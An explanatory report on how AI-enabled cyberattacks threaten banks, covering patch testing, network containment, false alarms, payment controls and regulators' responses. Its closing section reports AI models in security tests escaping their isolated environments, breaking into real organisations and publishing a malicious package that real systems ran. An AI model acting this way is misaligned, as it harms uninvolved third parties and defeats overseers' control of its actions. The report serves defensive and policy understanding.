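Banks test patches because a faulty one can do as much damage as an attack. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent customers a small file with new descriptions of attacks for its detection program. A mistake in the file crashed the program and, because the program runs deep inside Windows, the whole computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing at startup before they could receive a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

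The file was a routine update to attack descriptions, not a patch for a vulnerability, but it shows what happens when a supplier updates every customer at once. A bank with 10,000 computers could install a patch on 100 of them, wait a day and update the rest. A fault like CrowdStrike's would then disable only 100 computers, but the other 9,900 would stay open to attack for an extra day.

Whether to delay a patch for testing depends on how likely the patch is to cause a failure and how much the delay raises the chance of a break-in. Suppose one untested patch in 200 would stop payments, at a cost of €10 million, and a week of tests would catch every such fault. The tests are then worth €50,000 per patch on average. If a break-in would cost €20 million, waiting a week is a mistake if it raises the chance of a break-in by more than 1 in 400. The increase could easily be larger than that for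 an internet-facing server with a flaw criminals already exploit, but probably not for a computer in a locked room with no outside connection.

Most faults are far smaller than CrowdStrike's. Microsoft's October update stopped some users from adding certain network printers, a fault it fixed in November, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、2026年11月の月例更新* (2026). Existing printers kept working. Even small faults need testing and support staff, often the same people the bank needs for the next patch. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that security experts were already warning of this strain in October.

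### Systems that nobody can patch

Some flaws never get a patch because the supplier has stopped supporting the product or gone out of business. In a passage quoted by the security vendor Check Point, Whitehouse warned that patching alone would therefore not always be enough. A bank may also be unable to install an available patch for months, for example because the new version doesn't work with its ledger.

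The bank then has to shield the system instead. If it can't switch off the correction screen, it can put a filter in front of the payments program to reject any request to change the account number. It can also let only a few computers connect to the program, or hold every corrected payment until someone has phoned the customer. These measures don't alter the program itself, so staff can often set them up in hours.

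A filter may stop only the kind of request its author thought of. If the program also accepts corrections from a file that another system sends each night, a thief can use that file instead. So the bank should test the filter by trying to get past it, and set a date for replacing the old system. Anthropic similarly recommends protections that don't depend on any single patch arriving in time, such as multifactor authentication. Multifactor authentication wouldn't repair the correction screen, but it would make the screen harder to reach for a thief with a clerk's password.

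### Help for open-source maintainers

Companies that profit from open-source software have begun to pay for some of the repair work. In March, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to help maintainers check and fix the large number of reported flaws, according to the Atlantic Council. Anthropic also reports $4 million in direct donations under Glasswing, and the two sums may overlap.

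The largest amount is Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund, announced on 21 August. It provides credit for using Claude, not cash. Anthropic planned to start with a few large grants for patching widely used projects, automating scans and repairs, and making programs resistant to whole classes of attack. A maintainer can use the credit to have Claude draft 50 patches, but it doesn't pay for the time needed to read them.

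The fund also pays for OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic opened in October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA* (2026). Projects had submitted 116 applications by the announcement. The scanner sends its findings to maintainers without human review, which removes the queue at Anthropic but leaves the maintainers to check the findings themselves.

How much work that is depends on the project. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that penetration testers in a trial examined 97 serious findings and judged only one invalid and another 11 duplicates. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption software much of the internet uses, said that Anthropic's reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, had a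 worse experience. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 19 of the 34 findings he had analysed weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. The testers had looked only at findings rated high or critical, which may explain part of the difference.

Anthropic says the service is for teams that already keep up with their serious reports, which makes it a poor fit for the projects that most need help. Between early September and early November, Anthropic's list of candidates grew by nearly 12,000, while the number of known patches rose from 421 to 629. The public figures don't show whether the fund paid for any of those 208 additional patches.

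## How do banks limit the damage once an attacker is inside?

A bank with a long repair queue has to assume somebody will exploit a flaw before staff can fix it. Suppose 1,500 flaws are waiting, as in the earlier example, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an attacker in during the year. If those chances are independent, the bank has a 78 per cent chance of at least one break-in. Halving the queue only lowers that to 53 per cent, so the bank also needs to limit the harm a break-in can do.

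Limiting the damage moves spending from the perimeter (outward-facing firewalls and login pages) to the interior. ING's Daniele Tonella said in December that AI was forcing his bank to change how it defends itself. PYMNTS reports that ING is concentrating on separating its systems to raise attackers' costs, and that new features may arrive later as a result. Tonella had already argued in an interview with Ciobanu (2025), *ING’s CTO Daniele Tonella on fraud, cybersecurity, and the future of banking*, that a bank should make attacks too expensive to be worth it.

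AI weakens the argument that barriers protect a bank by making attacks expensive, since one attempt on AISI's range cost $1.19 with a DeepSeek model. A barrier that is tedious for a human attacker may hardly slow an AI agent, so banks gain most from barriers that close off a route completely.

Many security teams have no new money for containing attackers. In *The modern bank heist is already under way*, Kellermann reports that 54 per cent of 48 security chiefs surveyed at financial firms had received no budget increase. The sample is small, and Kellermann works for TrendAI, a security vendor.

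### Defences inside the network

Dividing the network means splitting it into parts and allowing only the connections that the bank's work requires. The enquiry service for loan brokers needs to look up loan applications, but it has no reason to contact the payments program. If the bank blocks that connection, an agent that takes over the enquiry service cannot reach the payments program directly, even if it tries a thousand times a minute. An attacker can still use the connections that the bank allows. In the example of the 1,000 findings, the attack went from the branch finder to the loan applications over an allowed connection.

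Least privilege applies the same idea to people and programs by giving each only the access its job needs. A thief with a clerk's stolen password might then be able to open the correction screen but not the list of users, so he couldn't create a second clerk account to approve his payments. After the ConnectWise attack, the FBI recommended least privilege for applications that many customers share, according to Soha. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) adds that administrators' tools should be reachable only from trusted networks or through dedicated routes.

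Older networks often check users only when they sign in. Under an approach often called zero trust, each system checks both the user and the machine at every request. A correct password from an unknown computer then fails, which hinders an AI agent that collects passwords and tries them everywhere. These checks help much less if the intruder controls an employee's own computer, because both the user and the machine appear legitimate.

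Changing a stolen password may not lock an attacker out. When someone signs in, the system usually issues a token, a temporary pass that can stay valid for hours. Staff have to cancel that too, and replace any access keys the attacker could have copied. The FBI advises victims to save the evidence before they revoke credentials, but without delaying urgent containment. Those aims conflict when an intruder can sign in 200 times in four minutes, as happened with ConnectWise. A bank can avoid the conflict by continuously copying its sign-in records to a separate store, so that the evidence is saved before anyone detects the attack.

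A decoy is a fake server, file or account that no employee has a reason to use. Anyone who touches it is either an intruder or an employee who did so by mistake, so decoys produce few false alarms. They work particularly well against automated attackers, because an agent that checks every neglected system is likely to check the fake ones too. Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX this way. A more careful attacker might recognise a decoy and avoid it.

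If these defenses fail, the bank will need backups to recover. An intruder with an administrator's powers can delete ordinary backups along with the originals, so the bank needs copies that nobody, including its own administrators, can change or erase for a fixed period. It should keep copies from several dates, because the latest copy may already contain the intruder's changes. Backups can restore a damaged ledger, but they can't undo the theft of data or recover money that has left the bank.

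### A three-hour intrusion

In this invented example, an intruder needs three hours to gain administrator access, about as long as in the fastest ARTEX attacks the FBI described. He begins at 8 p.m. on a Friday with a contractor's stolen password, and his agent makes a move every 45 minutes. The bank's detection program raises an alert at the first move.

The bank's staff take four hours after the alert to disconnect the attacker. The alert waits in a queue for 90 minutes, an analyst spends an hour collecting records, and it takes half an hour to reach the manager on call. The manager then needs an hour to get the owner of the payments system to agree to a shutdown.

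| Time since entry | The intruder | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Signs in to a supplier portal | Sees nothing unusual |
| 0:45 | Reaches a forgotten test server | The alert joins the queue |
| 1:30 | Finds a password there that opens a file server | Nobody has read the alert |
| 2:15 | Finds an administrator's saved password | An analyst opens the alert |
| 3:00 | Controls the payments system | The analyst is still collecting records |
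| 4:45 | Has had control for an hour and three quarters | Staff disconnect him |

Each delay would have been acceptable against an intruder who needed a week. If the bank halved its response time to two hours, it would disconnect this faster intruder at 2:45, with only 15 minutes to spare.

A second bank has the same network but lets a program act on the alert. The contractor's account has never used the test server before, so at 0:46 the program cuts the server off from everything except the security team's tools and ends the contractor's sessions. The intruder has reached only a test server with made-up customer data. The analyst still opens the alert at 2:15, but by then the attack has stopped.

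This only works if something triggers the alert. Suppose each of the intruder's four moves has a 40 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. The second bank then has an 87 per cent chance of catching him by the fourth move. Dividing its network further, so that he needs six moves, raises that to 95 per cent. The first bank gains much less from the same barriers, because they delay the intruder only until 4:30 and staff still disconnect him 15 minutes too late. Dividing the network therefore helps more when the response is automated. The true percentages would probably be lower, because an intruder who looks like an ordinary contractor at one move is likely to look like one at the next.

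### What false alarms cost

Suppose the second bank's program wrongly isolates 20 machines a day. Most are laptops, and each mistake costs about €200 in lost work, or €4,000 a day. But one mistake in a thousand isolates a server that approves card payments, which costs €2 million. This happens about once every 50 days, so it costs an average of €40,000 a day, ten times as much as the laptop mistakes.

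Crédit Mutuel's *Incident monétique national du samedi 30 août 2025* (2025) describes an internal failure that hit the authorisation servers of three French banks late on a Saturday afternoon. These servers normally check in under a second whether a payment is legitimate and the customer has enough money. Customers had trouble paying by card and withdrawing cash. No attacker was involved, but a program that wrongly isolated those servers could have much the same effect.

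The bank can require a person's approval before the program touches such a server, but approval took an hour in the example, and this is the server the thief most wants to reach. As a compromise, the bank can let the program block administrators' access to the server at once while card payments continue. The bank can also keep someone on duty at all hours with the authority to shut the server down.

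Kellermann argues for this type of automation, in which the bank decides in advance what the program may isolate and which sessions it may end. He calls waiting for layers of human approval an operational vulnerability, and the example supports him. However, 67 per cent of the security chiefs in his survey said that attackers had actively undermined their response, for instance by disabling tools or corrupting evidence. An intruder who learns the program's rules could deliberately set off false alarms to make the bank disconnect itself.

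### Turning systems off

Tonella told Bloomberg TV that ING shuts systems down "at the first smell of something not being exactly right", which means accepting many false alarms. If a shutdown costs €1 million and prevents a €50 million theft whenever the alarm is real, the policy saves money as long as more than one alarm in 50 is real. It makes sense for a bank with good detection, but would exhaust staff at a bank whose alarms are nearly all false.

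BRED, which has 1.7 million customers, made a similar choice after the attack on Tuesday 1 December. The bank closed its online banking and app and suspended certain transactions to prevent fraudulent transfers, according to BRED's *Information* (2026). Journal du Net's *La BRED suspend ses services en ligne après une attaque informatique* also points out that the attackers had not taken the services down.

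The shutdown was only partial. Card payments, salary payments and scheduled direct debits still went through, according to Clubic's *Identité et IBAN de clients volés lors d'une cyberattaque contre la BRED*. Customers couldn't make transfers or payments that needed the app. One customer complained on X about being cut off for hours without knowing when access would return.

On the evening of 2 December, BRED announced that it was gradually reopening its app and website. It warned that some transactions could still be delayed (Antoniuk, 2026, *Cyberattack on French bank BRED exposes customer data, disrupts transactions*). An independent outage-tracking website counted 911 reports of problems in the 24 hours to midday on Wednesday and 159 on Thursday.

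The attackers took the identity details of fewer than 3 per cent of BRED's customers, or at most 51,000 people, and in some cases their account numbers. The shutdown didn't prevent this theft. BRED had found no fraudulent transactions, and the shutdown may have prevented some, but nobody outside the bank can tell whether the attackers were about to try. Delubac, a smaller French bank, also lost customer data in November but blocked attempted fraud. BRED has not said who attacked it or how they got in, so there is no basis for calling the BRED breach an AI attack.

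Reopening is risky too, because an intruder who left a way back in can use it as soon as the systems return. Rayad Kamal Ayub, a consultant in Dubai, told Khaleej Times that before reopening, a bank must establish that its records are reliable, that the intruder no longer has access, and that customers won't suffer another loss. Reopening in stages helps, because the bank can restore access to balances and statements first and watch for trouble before it resumes transfers.

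### Stopping the money

Payment controls can still work after an intruder has beaten a bank's other defences. In the invented intrusion, the attacker controlled the payments system from 3:00 until 4:45. If the bank had held every first payment to a new recipient for four hours, none of his transfers would have left before staff disconnected him. An hourly cap of €500,000 on transfers to new recipients would still have let him steal about €1 million.

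Both controls have to run on a system the attacker can't change from the payments program, or he will switch them off. They also annoy honest customers, such as someone buying a car from a stranger on a Saturday.

Instant transfers leave almost no time for any of this. The money arrives within seconds at any hour, and the recipient can immediately send it on. The bank has to do its checks before it releases the payment, and it can't hold an instant transfer for four hours. The thieves at Arkéa used instant transfers on a Sunday. A bank could reasonably limit instant transfers to modest amounts, or to recipients the customer has paid before.

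Checking the payee means comparing the name on the payment with the name on the receiving account. This catches a thief who changes only the account number, as on the correction screen, but not one who also changes the name to an accomplice's.

Confirmation by a second route is stronger. Uosof Ahmadi of the company Maestro described one form, dynamic linking, to Khaleej Times. The customer gets a code that is valid only for one amount and one recipient. This would stop the fraud on the correction screen if the program checked the code again just before sending the money. If it checked only when the customer first entered the payment, the thief could still change the account afterwards.

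Criminals can also talk people into approving fraudulent payments. In a common scam, a caller claims to be from the bank's fraud department, mentions a suspicious payment and asks for the code to cancel it, but the code approves a payment to the caller. A caller who knows the customer's name and account number sounds convincing, so the data stolen from BRED could lead to thefts months later. Clubic reports that the bank advises customers to hang up and call back on a number they already know. Bank staff who phone a company about a large transfer should also use a number the bank had before the attack, since an intruder may have changed the one on file.

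### Rehearsing several failures at once

Banks have long rehearsed the loss of a building or a data centre. A failure at a shared supplier is harder, because it hits many banks at once and they all need the same help. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, urged the G20 countries to prepare for such a failure and for rebuilding critical systems and data from scratch, according to the Russian news site The Insider. Banque de France's *Le Groupe d’Experts Cyber du G7 publie les Éléments fondamentaux* (2025) had already announced guidance from the G7's group of cyber experts on responding to and recovering from major incidents collectively.

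A useful exercise might start with the bank's payments software supplier going offline on a Friday evening. An hour later, the organisers announce that the staff directory is down, so nobody can look up a phone number. Then the bank's outside emergency firm says it is busy with three other banks. Legal 500 warns of such shortages during surges of attacks and recommends arranging help in advance. During the exercise, technicians should also restore a real backup on spare machines and time it, because a bank that has never done so doesn't know how long recovery takes.

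The exercise should include other banks. ING's practice is sensible for ING, but if 20 banks see the same warning and all turn off their payment systems, they may cause the outage they were trying to prevent. The banks need to agree beforehand on which services to keep running and how to tell one another that a connection is safe again.

### Sharing warnings

A bank that has been attacked can protect others by warning them quickly. In South Korea, a warning from the first of the six large banks to be attacked could have let the other five block the address the attacker used against all six. Banks have automated part of this work. In FF News' *ING on AI Advancing Cyber Automation*, ING's Debbie Janeczek describes feeds that automatically add known malicious addresses and other traces of attacks to a bank's defences. FF News also reports that ING studies incidents at other organisations for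 early signs of new threats.

Such lists go out of date quickly, as the attacks in India showed, and an agent can also vary its methods from one target to the next. A description of what the attackers look for stays useful for longer. A Korean bank could still have used the warning "They are going after broker portals and staff sales tools" after the address had changed. However, acting on a description takes longer because a person has to read it first, whereas a program can block an address in a second.

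If an automatic feed wrongly lists a big cloud provider's address as malicious, every subscriber could block its own customers. A bank can reduce this risk by trying new entries on a few machines first, as it would with a patch.

Official warnings can take much longer. The FBI's notice about ARTEX came out more than two months after attackers began using the tool. Investigators need time to confirm what happened, and a victim may not want to reveal its weaknesses. Singapore's authorities issued an alert on 3 December after customer data thefts at two investment firms. A bank that receives an early warning may have to act before anyone knows the cause. For example, it might close a supplier connection overnight and reopen it if the warning turns out to be wrong.

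## What do financial authorities fear, and what do they require?

When a bank decides how much to spend on security, it counts its own likely losses and has little reason to count anyone else's. Suppose a €3 million project would prevent €2 million in expected losses at the bank and another €5 million at other banks and companies. The bank would lose €1 million on the project, but the economy as a whole would gain €4 million. This gap is the usual argument for rules. Aldasoro and colleagues list economic incentives, computing power and access to the best tools among the factors that will determine how much AI adds to systemic cyber risk, the danger that attacks harm the whole financial system.

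European authorities grew more worried during the spring. The ESRB rated systemic cyber risk "elevated" in March and "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). On 7 July, the ESRB published a formal warning, and the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the largest banks in the euro area and asked each for a plan.

### How one failure could spread

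The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) describes how problems at a shared supplier could reach many institutions at once and lead to a loss of confidence. The invented payments program can illustrate these steps, again with made-up figures.

On a Monday morning, three banks find that somebody has used the correction screen in their supplier's program to redirect payments. The supplier tells all its customers to switch the program off, so banks that the thief never touched can't send payments either. Sharing a supplier makes simultaneous outages far more likely. If three banks each have an outage one day in 1,000, all three are down together one day in a billion when the causes are unrelated, but one day in 1,000 when the outages all come from the same supplier.

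Next, other banks run short of cash. Suppose the banks that use the program normally send 30 per cent of all payments between banks, and can now receive payments but not send them. A bank with different software normally sends €1 billion and receives €1 billion over a ten-hour day, and it starts the day with €200 million in its account at the central bank. It still pays out €100 million an hour but now receives only €70 million, so the €200 million runs out after six hours and 40 minutes. The bank can then borrow, or it can stop making payments even though its own software is sound and nobody has hacked it, which leaves the banks expecting those payments short too.

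When a bank can't process payments, companies are affected within days. Suppose a builder has €100,000 in the bank, is waiting for €400,000 from a customer and owes €300,000 in wages on Friday. If the customer's payment doesn't arrive, the builder can't pay the wages, even though the business is profitable. An investment fund that has borrowed to buy bonds may have only hours. When bond prices fall, its lender requires more cash as security by the evening. If the fund's bank can't send the cash, the fund defaults even though it has the money, and the lender may sell the bonds and push prices down further.

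Finally, depositors may withdraw their money after an outage. A bank with €10 billion in deposits might keep €1.5 billion in cash and assets it can sell quickly, and lend out most of the rest. It could repay a tenth of its deposits, but if customers wanted a fifth back, it would be €500 million short and would have to sell loans at a loss. Customers can't move money through an app that is down, so the rush may come when the bank reopens. It could also spread to banks that had no outage, because customers don't know which banks use the affected software. In November the ECB suggested that customers be told to hold "sufficient cash" in case an attack affects their bank, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026).

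Authorities can interrupt this chain. Central banks lend to sound banks that are short of cash, so the second bank could borrow the missing €100 million and keep paying. But a loan doesn't restart the payments program, and lending works less well if an intruder may have altered the records, because a lender needs to know what the borrower owns.

Past incidents have mostly stopped at the first or second step. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 hit companies worldwide without causing a bank run, and the theft from Crédit Mutuel Arkéa cost about one per cent of the bank's own funds. The ESRB acknowledges that most attacks on financial firms have stayed within one institution. It argues that the system was safe partly because attacks rarely succeeded or overlapped, and because a coordinated attack on many firms was expensive. Cheaper attacks weaken all of those protections. The reasoning is sound,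 but nobody has measured how much weaker the protections now are.

### Three scenarios

The ESRB describes three hypothetical crises in order of severity, and attaches no probability to any of them.

In the mildest scenario, criminals with strong models steal from small banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies. Several cryptocurrency companies go bankrupt, but only one bank fails. Customers of small banks move their deposits to large ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which makes it more expensive for them to borrow. The damage comes from many separate losses that each look manageable, and no payment system stops.

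In the second scenario, foreign intelligence services get into most of the large EU banks and financial authorities within three months and stay hidden, without causing an outage. The banks notice oddities but dismiss them as noise. Foreign competitors use the stolen information for years to win contracts and market share. The resulting losses would be hard to tell from ordinary bad luck in business, so authorities would find this scenario the hardest to confirm or rule out.

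In the third scenario, a hostile state attacks the systems for payment, clearing (working out who owes what) and settlement (making the final transfer) at the same time. It also spreads false stories to frighten the public and leaks its AI model so that criminals join in. Losing these systems is especially dangerous because they often have no substitute. A customer can open an account at another bank, but banks can't quickly agree on another way to settle with one another.

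The last scenario can happen only if intelligence agencies misjudge the attacker's target and EU institutions have neither a comparable model nor a common system for sharing signs of an attack. The lack of a comparable model has become less realistic since the ESRB finished its analysis in June, because EU banks became able to apply for Anthropic's Mythos models in October.

### What the warnings ask for

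The ESRB can warn and recommend, but it can't order banks to act. In its warning, it mainly asks supervisors to give cyber risk suitable priority and to make sure that boards plan and pay for a response. It also wants operators of payment and settlement systems to review their defences, and the EU to secure access to new models. It will reassess the danger every quarter.

The ESRB also points to an existing framework through which EU financial authorities would coordinate during a major cross-border attack. Coordination matters in the invented Monday morning scenario because each bank sees only its own failed payments. Somebody has to notice that the failures have one cause before the supplier's other customers make things worse by guessing.

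Financial Stability Board (FSB) chair Andrew Bailey told G20 governments in a letter dated 28 August that the cyber risk from frontier AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes him as particularly worried about "highly concentrated third-party service providers".

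Bailey also asked governments to support the safe release of new models, according to the FSB (2026). Bank supervisors can't do much about that, since they have no authority over Anthropic or OpenAI. In his letter, he separately warns that investors are borrowing more to buy bonds and shares at high prices, which could make a fall in the markets worse. The two worries could combine, as with the fund in the example, because borrowers need working payments most on the day that prices fall.

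### The ECB's letter

In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's supervisory board, asks the chief executive of every large euro-area bank for an action plan by 31 October. The plan must name the measures, the people responsible, the resources and the dates. Buch describes the change in cyber threats as long-term and not tied to any single tool, so banks can't wait for Mythos to fall out of use.

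| Area | What the ECB suggests |
|---|---|
| Short term: exposed systems | List all systems, including suppliers' and open-source software, and reduce and watch those that face the internet |
| Short term: patches | Scan by priority, staff up for larger and more frequent rounds of patches, and put fast repairs into supplier contracts |
| Short term: detection | Watch sign-in records, network traffic and applications more closely |
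| Short term: management | Check whether budgets and staff are sufficient, train people, and ask suppliers how ready they are |
| Structural: defence in depth | Assume that outer defences will fail, divide the network, limit access, and replace or shield old technology |
| Structural: recovery | Rehearse zero-day attacks, destructive attacks and cloud outages, and share information with other banks |

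Most of this would have been good advice in 2020. Buch acknowledges that AI doesn't introduce entirely new risks but greatly increases the speed and scale of existing ones. A less familiar suggestion is that banks consider whether the risk of cyberattacks should affect how they grant loans. For example, a retailer is a riskier borrower than its accounts show if a cyberattack could close it for a month.

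The ECB relies on an existing law for this instead of new rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets binding technology-risk rules for financial firms and has applied since January 2025. Linklaters (2026), a law firm, describes the ECB as using DORA to focus attention on cyber resilience. Using an existing law saved a lot of time, since a new EU law can take years and the ECB gave banks less than four months.

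Relying on existing law also leaves the standard rather vague. Buch sets no specific deadline for installing an urgent patch, while the industry's own guidance gives time frames of days or hours. A fixed limit would be easier to enforce, but it could push banks into installing patches they haven't tested. With a plan, each bank can set different limits for its website and its ledger, but it might choose limits it already meets.

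A bank that ignored the letter would still have to deal with its assigned team of supervisors, who discuss the plan with it and follow its progress. Buch said in November that the ECB follows up more intensively when a bank's shortcomings are more serious, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026). In July she had told banks to fix without delay the relevant faults that inspectors had already found, some of them in a 2024 cyber stress test.

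The letter went only to the large banks, but criminals in the ESRB's mildest scenario target small banks and non-bank firms. The ESRB warns that the weakest link may affect the whole system. National authorities supervise most smaller firms. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the EU's three financial supervisory authorities are working with these national authorities to clarify what supervisors expect under the existing rules. Until that work is done, smaller firms, which have the fewest specialists, will have the least specific instructions.

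### What did the plans show?

The ECB promised to compare the plans, look for common weaknesses and share its conclusions with the banks, but it did not promise to publish them. The public evidence so far comes from its annual review of the banks, published on 19 November.

The ECB's review found deficiencies in cybersecurity, supplier management or technology controls at 92 per cent of the banks it supervises, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026). Nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to Walker's *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (2026). The review came out 19 days after the plans were due, so it is better evidence of what the plans have to fix than of whether they work. The 92 per cent figure also doesn't show how many banks would be easy to rob, because a deficiency could be anything from a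 flaw that exposes the payments system to a weak clause in a supplier's contract.

The ECB imposed new corrective measures on 78 banks this year, and only 12 per cent of the measures concerned operational risk, which includes technology failures. That share looks surprisingly low next to the 92 per cent, perhaps partly because the ECB has reformed its review to concentrate on the most severe problems, and issued half as many new measures as the year before. Many older demands are also still open, and a second demand would not help a bank that hasn't fixed last year's fault.

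The ECB also didn't ask for much more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Its overall requirement and guidance for the highest-quality capital rises only from 11.2 to 11.3 per cent of risk-weighted assets in 2027. This seems right for the danger described here, because extra capital would help a bank survive a theft like the one at Arkéa but can't restart a payments program.

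For 2027 to 2029, the ECB plans inspections of cybersecurity and outside suppliers, an analysis of AI-driven threats, and penetration tests under DORA. The tests should be more informative than banks' written plans, because a tester who reaches the payments system has shown that a control doesn't work.

The ECB will also examine how much banks depend on cloud companies and whether they could maintain or restore critical services if one failed. Libnanews' *Banks* connects this review to DORA, which requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for digital services. The three EU authorities use these registers to identify suppliers that are critical to the whole sector, and published the first list in November 2025. One of the authorities can examine a critical supplier's risk management and make recommendations to it, but banks remain responsible for their own services.

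Before an attack, the registers could show supervisors that 200 banks use the same payments program. But some institutions don't have to keep a register, and the ESRB warns that registers may miss open-source components and suppliers further down the chain. Barracuda's former contractor was one such supplier.

### Britain and other countries

British authorities acted earlier than the ECB but asked for less. In May the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement warning that frontier models may already surpass skilled practitioners in some areas of cyber work. Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI* reports that they also warned that firms which underinvest in security may become more exposed. The statement covers mostly the same topics as the ECB's letter, including governance and the handling of flaws.

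The UK regulators' warning reads as guidance. FinTech Global's *UK regulators warn firms on AI-driven cyber risks* (2026) reports that the authorities encourage firms to consider automated defences that can keep up with an AI attacker. For recovery, they refer firms to good practices from October 2025, and they stay in touch with the industry through CMORG, which published its own guidance in June. This takes a well-run bank very little time. The ECB's approach has an advantage with a badly run bank, because somebody has to sign a plan and a supervisor can later ask why the bank didn't act on it.

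Buch's letter also refers banks to advice from government cyber agencies in Singapore, Canada and Australia. A bank that operates in several countries has a lot of guidance to read, but much of it overlaps.

When South Korean firms checked their own systems after the autumn breaches, 23 per cent reported shortcomings, while the ECB's supervisors found deficiencies at 92 per cent of their banks. The figures measure different things, and the ECB's covers a wider range of faults, but the gap is still a reason for caution about self-assessments. The ECB's action plans begin as self-assessments.

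CERT-In's warnings in India were more specific than general advice, which made them easier to act on. Some firms still made only part of the repairs, so someone has to check that each firm has completed them.

| Measure | Whom it concerns | Force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firms | Law | In application since January 2025 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Law | Full application in December 2027 |
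| ECB letter | Large euro-area banks | Supervisor's expectation, based on DORA | Plans due 31 October 2026 |
| ESRB warning | Mainly EU authorities | Not binding | Reassessment every quarter |
| FSB letter | G20 governments, firms and suppliers | Advice | Published 31 August 2026 |
| UK joint statement | UK financial firms | Guidance | Published in May 2026 |

The Cyber Resilience Act may eventually do more about the correction screen than anything addressed to banks, because it requires manufacturers, who can change the code, to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. The Act does not fully apply until December 2027, and by then banks will have faced models like Mythos for more than a year and a half.

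### The United States

American authorities acted fast but mostly in private. In April, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks about Mythos. Such a meeting can get a chief executive's attention within a day, but it doesn't reach the thousands of smaller banks, and outsiders can't check what anyone agreed to do.

House Democrats sent questions to six large banks in June but, as the minority party, could not require them to answer. American Banker, a trade newspaper, had reported in May that US banking agencies had set no expectations comparable to those abroad.

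Some American banks had to write a plan anyway. The ECB supervises the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, and they faced the same October deadline, according to Pape's *ECB tells banks*. Much of a large bank's software serves all its branches, so work done for the ECB may well protect customers in New York too. Regional American banks without a euro-area subsidiary don't get this benefit.

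The most forceful US step was the Commerce Department's restriction of foreign access to Mythos 5 in June. The EU has little control over the models because nearly all the leading developers are in the United States or China, so it has concentrated on preparing banks. A European action plan can help banks defend against models the US restriction didn't cover, such as the cheap Chinese ones the Korean attacker used, but it doesn't slow the release of the next model.

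### Do the requirements get in the way of repairs?

The people who can write a credible plan are often the same people who rank flaws, test patches and answer alerts, so writing a report for the supervisor takes them away from work such as repairing the correction screen. Large banks are barely affected. If a plan takes 400 hours, a bank with 500 security staff spends less than an hour per person, while a bank with ten loses its whole team for a week. The ESRB similarly counts dealing with regulators among the fixed costs that weigh most on less well-equipped firms.

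The ESRB also acknowledges that the rules on testing and approving changes can themselves delay a defence against a fast-moving attack.

The ECB has accepted part of the objection. It moved its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on the new threat. It also offered to adjust inspections case by case, and it may give banks more time for older repairs that have little to do with the new threat but need the same specialists.

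The objection is much stronger against duplicate reports than against the plan itself. To write the plan, a bank has to list its systems, find out which ones face the internet and decide who may approve an emergency patch, all of which it needs to do anyway. In the example of the 1,000 findings, the list of systems alone saved days, which easily justifies a week's work. Giving another authority the same information in a different format gains the bank nothing. Authorities could avoid much of this duplication by accepting one another's forms, and a bank could help itself by writing the plan for its own engineers first.

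The relief is also temporary, because the postponed questionnaire is due in February, in the first year of the ECB's new programme of inspections and tests. The NCSC's Peter Haigh expects open models comparable to GPT-6 Astra to appear that year, so the ECB may soon have to decide again which requests to postpone.

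## What risks does a bank take on by running these models?

A bank that runs a cyber-capable model on its own systems reveals its weaknesses to another company's software, and in a penetration test it also instructs that software to attack. The agent may attack something outside its assignment, somebody may steal the list of flaws it finds, the developer may withdraw the model, and staff may accept a wrong finding or a harmful patch. The ECB accepts AI tools for finding flaws, but Buch asks banks to assess the risks thoroughly first and to keep people overseeing the tools.

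### Agents that leave their assignment

The known cases come from AI developers and testers. None had affected a bank by November, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*.

In July, OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment through a zero-day and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

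In one test, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins.

Anthropic at first blamed this more on the set-up than on the models. In September it disclosed a fourth incident and revised that view. It now thinks the models were reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards treating the real internet as a simulation.

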